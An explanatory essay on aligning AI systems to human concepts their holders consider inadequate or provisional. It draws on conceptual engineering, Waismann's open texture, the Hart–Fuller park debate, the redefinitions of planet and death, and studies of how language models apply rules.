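# Aligning AI to human concepts that their own holders consider inadequate or provisional

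## What it means to doubt one's own concept

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on what people want or value. People state what they want in words, and an AI has to work out what those words cover. The usual worry is that the AI will get this wrong. A different problem arises when the person giving the instruction thinks their own concept of what they are asking for is wrong or unfinished.

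Suppose the owner of a gardening forum asks an AI to remove harassment, and adds that their own idea of harassment isn't good enough. After ten years of moderating the forum, they can point to rulings they regret and kinds of post they never knew how to rule on, but they can't state a better rule. So they are asking the AI to act on a concept that they themselves consider inadequate.

Three terms help to specify what the owner doubts. A concept is what a person uses to sort things into a category and to reason about them. The owner uses *harassment* to sort posts and to infer that whoever wrote a harassing post deserves a warning. A conception is a person's current account of what falls under the concept and why, and it can be wrong or incomplete. The owner's might be "insulting or threatening a member more than once". The extension is the set of things the concept applies to, which here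 is all the posts that really are harassment, including any the owner has missed.

If the owner doubts only their conception, they already have a serviceable concept and need only correct their description of it. Doubt about the concept itself goes further, because the owner may have to decide what should count from now on rather than discover what already does. Philosophers call assessing concepts and deliberately changing them conceptual engineering. Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), in *A Guided Tour of Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, warn that people in this field distinguish concepts, conceptions and beliefs in different ways, and that under some of these distinctions many attempts to change a concept change something else instead. The owner's remark fits either kind of doubt, and most people who make such a remark probably couldn't tell which they meant.

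### Planet and death

Whole professions have doubted their own concepts, as astronomers did with *planet*. The word comes from the Greek for "wanderer", and for most of history a planet was a bright speck that moved differently from the stars. Telescopes then showed that these specks were bodies circling the Sun. Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto in 1930, and for decades textbooks listed nine planets. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) traces the trouble to the Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies where Pluto turned out to have thousands of neighbours. In 2005 astronomers found Eris, which is slightly smaller than Pluto in diameter but about 25 percent more massive, so it was hard to see why Pluto should count as a planet if Eris didn't.

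The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which sets the official terms, took up the definition of a planet in Prague in August 2006. The draft that the IAU (2006) published on 16 August would have given the Solar System 12 planets, including Pluto. On 24 August its members instead voted for a definition under which a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit (IAU, 2006). Pluto fails the last condition, which leaves eight planets. The resolution that made Pluto a "dwarf planet" passed by 237 votes to 157. Pluto's status is still disputed twenty years later, and NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, wants to make it a planet again, according to ntv's *Nasa-Chef entfacht Streit um Planetenstatus von Pluto neu* (2026).

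For most of history a stopped heart was a good enough sign of death, because the brain died within minutes of it. Mechanical ventilators made it possible for a patient's heart to keep beating although the brain would never work again, and hospital beds began to fill with such patients. *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (Beecher, Adams and colleagues, 1968), the report of a Harvard Medical School committee, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The committee's two reasons were the burden on patients, families and hospitals, and the concern that "obsolete criteria" could lead to controversy over obtaining organs for transplant.

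*Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) traces what followed in American law. Kansas recognised brain death by statute in 1970. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law now in force in 37 states, followed in 1981. Under the act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss either of circulation and breathing or of all functions of the entire brain. An attempt to revise it began in 2020 and stopped in 2023 without agreement. *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death* (Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed some forty experts from 18 countries. They agreed that a single worldwide definition would help and agreed on the wording of a brain-based concept of death, but reached no consensus on which definition the world should adopt. *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (Stein, 2026) reported in November that bioethicists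 are questioning a way of retrieving organs that keeps blood flowing through them. The dead donor rule forbids taking vital organs from a donor who is still alive, so it can be no clearer than the concept of death.

The Harvard committee may not have changed the concept of death. Beecher, its chairman, thought that only "a very bold man" would try to define death. On Clinton's reading, Beecher left the definition to philosophers and theologians and treated the criteria as a technical problem, so doctors could change how they declare death without changing what death is. This is another instance of the owner's ambiguity, and here the stakes were high.

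### Ways a concept can fall short

Cappelen and Plunkett sort defects by whether they damage reasoning, moral or political values, progress in a theory, or the meaning itself, which can be incoherent, incomplete or missing. A slightly different division is more useful for deciding what an AI should do.

- A concept can leave some cases undecided. The IAU's 2006 definition covers only our own Solar System, so it yields no verdict on the roughly 6,000 worlds that astronomers have found around other stars. (Philosophers use "open texture" for the standing possibility that such a case will turn up.)
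- It can be blurred at the edge. Asteroids share the orbits of Earth and Jupiter, so neither planet has strictly "cleared" its neighbourhood, and the definition contains no figure for how much debris is too much.
- It can be inconsistent. Scharp (2020), in *Philosophy as the Study of Defective Concepts*, holds that truth is like this. Take a sentence that states of itself that it is not true. If it is true, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Scharp blames the rules that make up the concept, and finds no slip in the reasoning.
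- It can apply to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. There is no such substance.
- It can do harm, or fail at the job people need it for. By 1968 the heartbeat test for death still gave clear answers. The committee's complaint was about what those answers led to in hospitals.

These defects need different repairs. Someone can fill a gap without changing any old verdict, but removing a contradiction means giving up something people believed. Cappelen and Plunkett list four responses to a defect: live with it, improve the concept, replace it for certain purposes, or abandon it. The forum owner may face several defects at once. They may have written their rules with single messages in mind and have no view on crowds. They may also believe that unwanted messages are harassment and that criticism of a seller never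 is, beliefs that conflict when someone sends a seller unwanted criticism.

It also matters who has noticed the defect. The forum owner admits the defect in their own concept, but in other cases the holder sees nothing wrong and an outsider alleges a defect. Beecher and colleagues recount a 1958 Arkansas case about a couple in a car crash. The husband was dead at the scene, and the wife died after 17 days in a coma. A petitioner offered to prove by "modern medical science" that they had died at the same moment. The court refused to hear the evidence because it considered it settled that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead." Ten years later, the Harvard committee called such criteria obsolete.

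An outsider is sometimes plainly right that a person's concept is defective. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of young children who watch an adult pour the same amount of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and who believe that the tall glass holds more. The children lack the adult concept of volume and do not know it. But an AI that acts on a defect the holder has not admitted overrides the person it works for, so it should be as sure of the defect as the adult is that the two amounts are equal. When the holder admits the defect, the AI has at least some permission to depart from the holder's verdicts, but the admission alone does not show how far or in which direction.

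A provisional concept is one that its holder uses now but expects or wants to revise. A vague concept need not be provisional; *tall* is vague, and nobody plans to fix it. A provisional concept can also be precise. In 2018 the IAU adopted a working definition for planets of other stars, which requires, among other conditions, that a planet be lighter than 13 Jupiters and have at most 1/25 the mass of the body it orbits. These limits are precise but provisional, and National Geographic reports that some astronomers find the 13-Jupiter limit too rigid. Similarly, the forum owner might rule on every post consistently and without hesitating, yet still distrust the rulings. So an AI can't detect a provisional concept by looking for hesitation or for disagreement between moderators.

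### What the AI could aim at

There are at least six things the AI could take as its target.

The AI could treat each post as the owner would treat it today. Or it could do whatever serves the owner's purpose in having a rule against harassment. The Harvard committee reasoned partly from purpose, considering what hospitals and transplant surgeons needed.

Or it could look for the referent, the thing in the world that the word picks out even when people describe it badly. Theories of reference differ on what determines a word's referent. One method, from the philosopher David Lewis, is to collect the platitudes that people accept about something and then find the real thing that comes closest to satisfying them. Scharp describes this method in order to reject it.

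Another target is the concept the owner would reach on reflection, given more facts, more time and better arguments. This differs from the referent of the current concept, because reflection might lead the owner to deliberately adopt a concept that refers to something else.

The AI could also work with several readings of a concept at once. American law does something like this with death. The 1981 act joins two criteria with an "or", and Clinton reports that its drafters deliberately left open how the two relate. *An Investigation into the Public’s Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* explains that New Jersey goes further and lets people with a religious objection opt out of the brain criterion.

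Finally, the AI could drop the concept and use other concepts instead. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* collects proposals that include one from physicians who would abandon the concept of brain death. In one version, the examination would assess only neurological function, and nobody would equate the result with biological death.

This matters because the targets disagree in practice. Suppose a member of the gardening forum posts a civil complaint that a seed seller sent out mislabelled packets. The post quotes nine of the seller's public messages and ends by inviting everyone to ask the seller about it. Within a day, sixty members have each sent the seller one polite question, and the seller is about to quit the forum.

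| Target | What the AI goes by | What happens to the post |
|---|---|---|
| Present verdicts | The owner has always left civil complaints up | It stays |
| Purpose | The owner wanted a rule so that members would not be driven away | It goes |
| Referent | The clear past cases turn out to share one feature, a person who keeps pursuing someone after being told to stop | It stays, unless the author has a history with the seller |
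| Concept on reflection | The owner, after hearing from buyers and sellers, would probably blame the crowd and not the complaint | It stays, and the AI stops the messages |
| Several readings | The readings conflict | The AI asks the owner |
| Dropping the concept | Separate rules on threats, private information and sending a crowd after someone | The complaint stays and the invitation goes |

The present verdicts and the referent agree here, but for unrelated reasons. If the forum's logs showed that the author had followed the seller from another site under a different name, the answer based on the referent would change, but an owner who never reads the logs would still give the same verdict.

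All six have problems. The owner has just called their present verdicts inadequate. Following the purpose alone would mean removing any true complaint that hurt a seller badly enough, and the owner presumably wanted to protect buyers as well. The reflection row depends on guessing the result of thinking that nobody has done yet. Asking the owner is safe but slow, and the owner may not know the answer. Separate rules are easier to apply, but they no longer do quite what the owner asked for.

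### The simple view

On a simple view, an AI is aligned only if it grasps the concepts that matter morally to people, so the job is to teach it *harassment*, *fairness*, *death* and the rest. Rane and colleagues defend a version of this view, arguing that AI systems must understand the world through the concepts humans use before anyone can attempt to align values. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. It would be useless to tell such a system to protect wolves, because it doesn't have the concept of a wolf.

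Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that what a person values, and even what they can value, depends on the concepts they are currently using. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's values from their behavior, and showed that a system that ignores people's concepts can get their values systematically wrong. They propose inferring the concepts and values together.

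This seems right as a necessary condition, because an AI with no grasp of what the owner means by harassment couldn't find the gaps in that concept. But the concept the owner is "currently using" is the one they distrust, and a system that inferred it perfectly from ten years of rulings would have the same gaps. Likewise, an AI that shared the child's concept in the juice example would divide the juice by the height of the glass, and the child would be content with the result.

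Rane and colleagues recognize that concepts change, with *atom* (from a Greek word for "indivisible") and *planet* among their examples, and they want AI systems that adapt to people through interaction. *Alignment Games* (2026) takes up that kind of adaptation, setting out structured exchanges in which a person and an AI find and repair differences in how each understands a task, such as making something "visually appealing for a five-year-old". Those exchanges might well help the forum owner say what is bothering them. But they start from a mismatch between two parties, while the owner is dissatisfied with their own concept and would remain so even if the AI matched it exactly.

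The simple view is hardest to defend where people agree that a concept matters but disagree about what it is. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) requires a system to be able to define moral values and represent them correctly, but acknowledges that one of them, human dignity, has no clear definition, or has several that people still dispute. A correct representation of dignity would have to include the dispute. A plainer standard doesn't avoid the problem. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a common conception of alignment in which an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do. The forum owner wants harassment removed, but wants something better than their own idea of harassment to determine what is removed, and every row of the table is an attempt to do what they want.

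## Open texture: why no definition covers every case

The forum owner might try to solve the problem with a better definition of harassment, adding a clause on crowds, another on old grudges, and so on until it covers every case. In "Verifiability" (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most of the concepts people use to describe the world can never be defined this completely. Waismann had belonged to the Vienna Circle, whose members held that a statement means whatever would verify it. The paper attacked a crude form of that view, but philosophers and lawyers now read it mostly for its account of definition.

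### Waismann's argument

Waismann starts with the statement that there is a cat next door. Someone could check this by going to look, patting the animal and hearing it purr. But if it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, Waismann asks whether it would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. He also imagines a friend who vanishes just as one goes to shake hands, and a being that looks and talks like a man but is only about nine inches tall. Even gold, which seems precisely defined, is open to such cases, since a substance might look like gold and pass every chemical test for gold, yet give off a new kind of radiation. Waismann grants that such things do not happen, but his argument requires only that they could.

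A closer look at the cat wouldn't settle whether the word applies. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say that a word has open texture if there could be a thing such that neither the word's established use nor any fact about the thing determines whether the word applies to it. Waismann's German term for this was *Porosität der Begriffe*, "the porosity of concepts".

Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, sets out the order of the reasoning. Waismann traces incomplete verification to incomplete definitions, and incomplete definitions to incomplete descriptions. Applied to a person instructing an AI, the argument runs like this:

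1. A description of a real thing can always be extended. The lengths of a triangle's three sides fix everything else about its shape, but nobody could list everything about a cat or a forum post.
2. People who define a concept, or teach it by examples, limit it only in the directions they have thought of. They define gold so as to tell it from other metals, and for present needs that is enough.
3. So something could turn up that fits everything laid down so far and is odd in a direction nobody considered.
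4. For some such things, nothing about the concept's past use determines whether it applies.
5. So no finite definition or set of examples settles every possible case, and an AI with nothing else to go on has an incomplete target.

Some of these cases are no longer imaginary. Shapiro and Roberts discuss *mother*, an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. People used to be able to assume that the same woman produced the egg, carried the child and (adoption aside) raised it. Reproductive technology made it possible for these to be different women, and the meaning of *mother* didn't settle which of them it applied to. Ventilators created a similar problem for *death*.

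### Vagueness, ambiguity and ignorance

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. *Heap* and *pink* are vague because people's use of them fluctuates at the edges, and a more accurate rule can fix that. Shapiro and Roberts, for example, suggest calling a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. The forum owner can likewise rule that five unanswered messages count as too much persistence. With open texture, the owner can't write the missing rule in advance because they don't know where the gap is. But Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, concedes that the usual definition of open texture may also fit the borderline cases of vague words, and adds that open-texture cases typically come "out of the blue".

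An ambiguous word has two or more established meanings. On a gardening forum, "plant" can refer to a shrub or to a seller's accomplice posing as a happy customer. The AI only has to find out which meaning the speaker intended.

Ignorance is also different from open texture. If the AI doesn't know whether two accounts belong to one person, it lacks a fact, but there may be nothing wrong with the concept of harassment. Waismann's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody can check every even number, yet all the concepts in the conjecture are exact.

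### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument is weakest where it moves from cases that nobody foresaw to cases that nothing determines. A rule can settle cases nobody has thought of, as the definition of an even number does for billions of numbers that no one will ever consider. If chemists use "gold" to mean whatever has atomic number 79, then a sample with that number is gold even if it emits strange radiation, and the chemists have learned something surprising about gold.

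In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025), Ben-Yami similarly criticizes Waismann for not satisfactorily separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge, and for seeming to think that only definitions draw boundaries. Ben-Yami also rejects Waismann's description of open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and prefers to follow Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose work supplied one of Waismann's key examples. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a chair that disappears and comes back. He asks whether people attach no meaning to "chair" because they have no rules for such a case, and plainly expects the answer no.

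The criticism weakens the gold example, but it does much less damage to *mother*. Everyone may know who produced the egg, who carried the child and who raised it, and still be unable to say who the mother is. Many philosophers would exempt gold from open texture anyway, because they think words for natural kinds refer to whatever shares a certain underlying nature, which science can discover. Shapiro and Roberts take no side, but point out that it is hard to tell which words people intend that way, and that sorting depends on purpose. For example, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. Harassment has no underlying nature comparable to gold's atomic number, so the owner can't rely on this view to settle what the word covers.

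The last step, which concludes that the target is incomplete, needs more repair, because it is easy to make a target complete. The owner can end the definition with "and nothing else counts". A trained classifier labels any post it is given, including posts unlike anything in its training data. But no finite definition can guarantee that the owner will still agree with the result when a strange case arrives. This is close to Waismann's own claim that definitions of open terms are "always corrigible or emendable".

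An AI also doesn't need to be ready for every possible case, as long as new cases resemble old ones. Shapiro and Roberts note that people make their terms precise enough for the purpose at hand. A gardening forum, for example, won't have to decide whether an animal that rises from the dead is a cat. But a fixed rule gives people a reason to invent new kinds of cases. Once members know exactly which messages the AI removes, a member with a grudge will look for something the rule doesn't cover.

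We can still draw the weaker conclusion that any finite definition rich enough to be useful will classify cases its author never considered. The author would reject some of those classifications but can't list them in advance.

### Which beliefs belong to the concept

The owner might still hope to fix a core of analytic sentences, which are true by definition, and let everything else vary. Shapiro and Roberts compare open texture with Waismann's later series of papers on analyticity, which he published from 1949 to 1953 and never finished. Waismann first proposes that a sentence is analytic if definitions can turn it into a truth of logic. He then tries the sentence "Time is measurable". It seems to be part of what *time* means, but we have no definition of time to derive it from, only the word's many uses. Some of them suggest measurement ("timepiece") and others don't ("have a good time"),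 and no sharp line separates the uses that are characteristic of the concept from the rest.

Waismann still thought it useful to call some sentences analytic. On Shapiro and Roberts's reading, the label marks what speakers assume when they use a word, and open texture often becomes apparent when one of those assumptions fails.

If this is right, the owner can't cleanly separate doubt about the concept from doubt about the conception. "Harassment is unwelcome to its target" might be part of the concept, or just a belief the owner has always held about harassment. An AI told to hold the concept fixed and correct only the owner's beliefs would have to make a distinction that the owner has never made in using the word.

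### Are mathematical concepts closed?

Waismann thought mathematics was exempt from open texture. Shapiro answers that many mathematical concepts became closed only after people worked on them. The main example is *polyhedron*, a solid with flat faces, whose history Imre Lakatos reconstructed in *Proofs and Refutations*. Leonhard Euler had found that V − E + F = 2 for a polyhedron with V vertices, E edges and F faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has twice as many of each, so it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

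Either the formula is false or the hollow cube is not a polyhedron. Mathematicians had been proving theorems about polyhedra since antiquity, but nothing in that practice settled which was true. Some dismissed such solids as "monsters", some restricted the theorem to simpler shapes, and others looked for a more general theorem that covered both kinds. Shapiro judges that "a decision had to be made", that people made different ones, and that more than one of these decisions taught mathematicians a good deal about geometry.

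Shapiro gives a similar account of *computable*. Some functions have no value for some inputs, as division has none when the divisor is zero. Under the modern definition, a procedure that computes such a function may run forever on those inputs. Two critics, Oliver and Smiley, hold that it must report that there is no value. Shapiro thinks nothing mathematicians had said or done by the 1930s favoured either position.

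*Same size* went wrong in another way, because people already had two principles for it, and they conflict for infinite collections. One is that a part is smaller than the whole, and the other is that two collections are the same size if their members pair off one to one. The even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, yet the two collections pair off exactly. Georg Cantor's theory, now standard, drops the principle about parts. Paolo Mancosu has shown that a consistent theory can keep it and drop the other one, though it is less elegant. An AI that looked only for gaps in the owner's rules, like the one the hollow cube exposed, would miss conflicts like this.

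### Cases to discover and cases to decide

Euler's contemporaries could find V − E + F for a hollow cube by counting, but they could not settle that way whether the hollow cube was a polyhedron. An AI that works with an unfinished concept will meet both kinds of question and needs to handle them differently. If it needs to know whether the person who wrote a complaint followed the seller from another site, it should check the forum's logs, which may show this. But the owner may know every fact and still be unable to say whether sixty polite questions from sixty people add up to harassment, and then somebody has to decide whether the concept covers them.

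The AI can't make that decision by collecting more data about present use. If it polls a thousand moderators about the sixty messages and 540 call them harassment, it learns how moderators are inclined to classify them. To turn that result into a ruling, it has to assume that a narrow majority's inclination should count, and the concept's past use doesn't support that assumption.

A good objection is that if 990 of the thousand had agreed at once, it would be odd to insist that the concept left the case open. Their shared readiness to apply the word was arguably already part of its established use, and the poll revealed it. So polls can show that an apparently undecided case had an answer, but they don't help when well-informed people disagree or when their answers change with the wording of the question.

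Philosophers known as epistemicists hold that every borderline case of a vague word has a right answer that nobody can know. Even if this is true of "harassment", the AI can't look up the answer, and the owner still has to decide what happens to the post.

A decision need not be arbitrary. Mathematicians chose between accounts of polyhedra partly by what each let them prove. Shapiro and Roberts list three things a community can do with an unexpected case: rule on it, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as *gestational mother*. (How far an AI may propose such changes, and when it should ask, are separate questions.)

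### Vehicles in the park

H. L. A. Hart brought open texture into legal philosophy in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The standard example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car falls within the rule's core of settled meaning, but roller skates or a toy car fall in what Hart called the "penumbra of doubt", and judges regularly have to decide such cases.

Hart explained that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are unfinished too. In his example, they had weighed quiet in the park against ordinary cars, but not against the pleasure children get from an electric toy car. When one appears, somebody must choose between those interests, and the choice makes the aim more definite.

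Thornton (2023) argues in *Closing In on Open Texture* that Hart and Waismann were writing about different phenomena, and that Hart's is closer to ordinary vagueness in law. Ogleznev likewise notes that roller skates and motorised wheelchairs are familiar objects, unlike a cat that suddenly becomes nine feet tall. A park authority can therefore list the familiar doubtful cases and rule on them beforehand, which nobody can do for Waismann's cases.

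The open texture Hart described can arise without a court or even a dispute. *Metis AI* (2026), which classifies tasks that are hard to hand over to AI, gives the example of a person judging whether their own project has made "reasonable progress" under the terms of a grant.

In 1958 Lon Fuller replied to a lecture in which Hart had already used the park example. Fuller imagined that local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in working order and is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule forbids it. Fuller also described a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man nods off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but isn't yet asleep. Read literally, the rule applies only to the first man, but anyone who knows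 its purpose would want the opposite. Fuller concluded that people can't apply even the apparently clear core of a rule without some idea of its purpose.

Fuller seems to be right about that, and purpose settles some cases that the words leave open. But it can't settle every case, because purposes have gaps too. "Keep the park peaceful" doesn't settle whether the toy car is allowed if nobody has considered whether happy, noisy children count as peaceful.

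On Hart's account, an AI that enforces written rules could handle the cars by itself, but it would need to notice when it had reached the penumbra and stop presenting its verdict as what the rule requires. On Fuller's account, it couldn't find the core without knowing why the rule exists. An AI that followed only the words would have the memorial towed away, while one free to act on the rule's purpose might let in a silent electric car that everybody wanted to keep out.

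### How language models apply such rules

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models respond to both the words of a rule and its purpose. They used four rules, including the ban on vehicles in the park, and wrote cases for each that broke the words, the purpose, both or neither. One rule bans dogs from a restaurant to stop unruly pets disturbing customers. A blind man's well-trained guide dog breaks only the words, and a naughty pet monkey breaks only the purpose. In the first experiment, 115 people and 240 runs of each of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, rated on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken the rule. Some rated published cases, and others rated new ones written after the models' training data ended.

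Words and purpose both affected people's ratings and those of every model. People gave the words slightly less weight in the new cases than in the old ones (an effect of 2.78, against 3.08). The models moved in the same direction, which memorised answers would not explain. The researchers then tested four newer, smaller models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, on the same cases with varied instructions and reversed scales. The median correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was about 0.91, and no correlation was below 0.775.

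This is good evidence that models can read a rule somewhat as Fuller thought people should. But averages don't show how much people disagree. Human ratings of the same case had a standard deviation of 1.16, against 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus, even though the researchers set each model's randomness to match the human spread as closely as they could. Disagreement among informed people is one of the few signs that a case needs a decision, and a model that gives nearly the same rating every time doesn't reproduce that disagreement.

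Nunes and colleagues also reused older data on time pressure. People who had to wait 15 seconds before answering gave more weight to a rule's words (0.66 against 0.48) and less to its purpose (0.24 against 0.39) than people who had to answer within four seconds. So an AI that aims at people's present verdicts would first have to settle how much time to give them to think.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, found much less reliable behavior. They gave 15 models 138 scenarios about insurance claims and phrased the question about each in nine ways, for instance by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes" or adding a "not". Of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a scenario, only 9 produced the same judgment under all nine phrasings. Some of the phrasings are hard for people too, but even without the four most disruptive ones, the models gave consistent judgments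 on only a third of the items. GPT-4's judgments were closest to people's. Its answers to the plainest phrasing accounted for 60 percent of the variation in how many people thought a claim was covered. But it could still be badly wrong. In one scenario, a sculptor's paint-filled bathtub cracked and leaked through the floor, and the policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17 percent of people thought it covered the paint, while GPT-4 strongly favored paying the claim.

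Most of these models were small, some were trained only to predict text, and GPT-4 is several generations old, so the figures reveal little about current systems. *Prompting from the bench* is better evidence against some judges' argument that a model must know what ordinary people mean by a word because it has read so much ordinary text. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art models are less sensitive to phrasing than smaller ones, though they still sometimes give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question.

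Better models will not remove the difficulty with cases that need a decision about what a term should cover. An American judge, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that such an answer adopts one view of what the term should cover, presents it as an empirical fact and omits the rival readings at issue in the case. A more accurate model could do this just as easily, and more people would believe it.

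*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that lawmakers sometimes use open-ended words like "reasonable" and "unconscionable" on purpose, to leave the decision to the courts, and that better document retrieval won't help a model apply them because no document contains the answer. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes training legal AI on formally verified law, suggests that a program could still check whether an argument about competing rights discusses every right affected and whether each deductive step is valid. Arguments for either side could pass both checks.

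## Conceptual engineering: changing a concept on purpose

Past use of the word "harassment" doesn't settle whether it applies to a crowd that sends one seller sixty polite questions, so someone has to decide. The forum owner could rule on this case alone or change the concept so that it covers crowds from now on. Philosophers have developed several methods for deliberately changing concepts, which differ mainly in their criteria for a better concept.

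### Making a concept more exact

Rudolf Carnap, who like Waismann belonged to the Vienna Circle, called his method explication. It replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that can do the same work for some purpose. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap set four requirements for the new concept:

- Similarity: people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one.
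- Exactness: explicit rules fix how to use it.
- Fruitfulness: it lets people state many general laws.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap's example was *fish*. People once counted whales as fish because whales live in water. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales. It was somewhat less similar to the old concept but much more fruitful, because zoologists could find far more that was true of all the animals it covered.

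*Planet* is a harder case. According to IMCCE's *Planet*, an encyclopedia page from an astronomy institute in Paris, astronomers split in 2006 between two definitions. Under the physical definition, a planet is a body made round by its own gravity, and 12 bodies qualified. Eight qualified under the dynamical definition, in which a planet dominates its surroundings by gravity and therefore has a nearly circular orbit close to the plane of Earth's orbit.

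It isn't obvious which definition is more similar to the old concept. The physical one keeps all nine textbook planets but adds three, while the dynamical one adds none but loses Pluto. The physical definition is simpler, since it mentions only the body itself. Which is more fruitful depends on the science. Roundness is useful for studying the insides and surfaces of these bodies, but dominance is more useful for studying how orbits form. The definition astronomers adopted combines the two and isn't very exact. In a footnote to its resolution, the IAU promised a separate process for assigning borderline objects to the dwarf planets or to some other category.

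So Carnap's requirements don't select a concept until someone says what the concept is for. Herman Cappelen makes this point in a chapter of *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, eds., 2020). He cites W. V. Quine's advice to pick out the functions that make an unclear expression worth the trouble, find a clear substitute that fulfils them, and treat everything else about the old expression as "don't-cares". To explicate *harassment*, an AI would need to know which features of the old concept are don't-cares to the forum owner, who has probably never thought about it.

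### Asking what a concept is for

The philosopher Sally Haslanger uses a method called ameliorative analysis, which means asking why people have a concept at all and which concept would best serve that purpose. In a paper from 2000, she applied it to gender, with the purpose of fighting injustice. She defined a woman, roughly, as someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features that people take as signs of a female role in reproduction. A society without this subordination would therefore contain no women, a consequence Haslanger accepted.

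In her chapter for Burgess and colleagues, Haslanger calls part of this definition a mistake. Although its purpose seemed clearly good, it excludes some of the women it was supposed to help, including those whom other people prevent from presenting as women. She still thinks the definition exposes something real about how societies sort people, but she no longer offers it as an adequate replacement for the ordinary concept.

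The same chapter separates two kinds of improvement. In the first, people better understand what a concept already covers. King William III of England believed that England could avoid war with France, but he had no idea of nuclear war. People today can distinguish kinds of war that he couldn't, but they are still thinking about the same broad thing. In the second, people change what the concept covers. They may do this to state more truths, for convenience (*lunch* once meant a light meal at any hour), or for moral reasons, such as to include same-sex couples in a legal concept of marriage that excludes them. A forum owner who doubts only their conception of harassment needs the first kind of improvement, and one who doubts the concept itself may need the second.

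Engineers choosing measures for AI systems already have to ask what a concept is for. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) take the example of a system that decides who gets a loan. A bank could check whether the system approves different groups at equal rates, or whether it mistakenly approves them at equal rates. Mathematicians have proved that a system can almost never satisfy all the common measures of fairness at once, so the bank has to choose. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend first identifying why the concept of fairness is worth having, then choosing a conception that serves that function in the setting, and only then deriving a measure. In simulations they cite, equal approval rates led the bank to give disadvantaged groups many loans they couldn't repay, which sometimes left them worse off than if they had received no loan. Equal rates of mistaken approval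 didn't have this effect. That is a good reason to prefer the second measure if the purpose of fairness in lending is to protect people's finances, but the simulations can't establish that this is its purpose.

### Replacing a concept that contradicts itself

Kevin Scharp recommends a more drastic change to the concept of *truth*. The contradiction in that concept comes from combining two rules that are harmless alone. One lets people infer from a sentence that the sentence is true, and the other lets them infer the sentence from the claim that it is true.

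In *Replacing Truth* (2013), Scharp splits truth into two concepts, one for each rule. Any sentence that holds is *ascending true*, but a sentence can be ascending true without holding. Any sentence that is *descending true* holds, but some sentences hold without being descending true, such as "This sentence is not descending true."

1. If it were descending true, it would hold, and then it would not be descending true. So it is not descending true.
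2. That is exactly what it states, so it holds.
3. Since it holds, it is ascending true.

The reasoning stops there, because no rule leads from "it holds" to "it is descending true". The two concepts give the same result for ordinary sentences, so people can keep using "true" in everyday conversation and reserve the replacements for logic and linguistics.

The forum owner could similarly address their conflicting beliefs about unwanted criticism by splitting the concept into *unwelcome contact*, which covers every unwanted message, and *abuse*, which never covers criticism of a seller. The sixty questions would then be unwelcome contact but not abuse, so the AI could slow the messages down without giving anyone a warning.

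### Improving a concept or keeping it working

Carnap, Haslanger and Scharp all set out to improve a concept. Jeroen Hopster and Guido Löhr argue that people often revise concepts for a more modest reason: technology has changed the world and the old concept has stopped working. Van de Poel (2025) takes up this idea in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*.

The standard example is death. In 1940 doctors had no use for a concept of brain death. Once ventilators came into use, doctors and families could no longer rely on the existing concept to work out what they owed to some patients. The new concept of brain death was an improvement on that confusion, but it isn't clear that it was an improvement on the situation in 1940, when the old concept worked well for the patients doctors had. Hopster and Löhr call this kind of change adaptation.

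The distinction is useful for an AI because the two kinds of change need different justifications. Suppose the gardening forum adds a button that sends a message to every member at once, and the owner's rules about persistence stop making sense. An AI could test a proposed repair against a standard the owner already had, by checking whether the rules again do what they did before the button. To justify improving rules that were working as usual, the AI would need a standard that the old rules failed to meet, and the owner might not share it.

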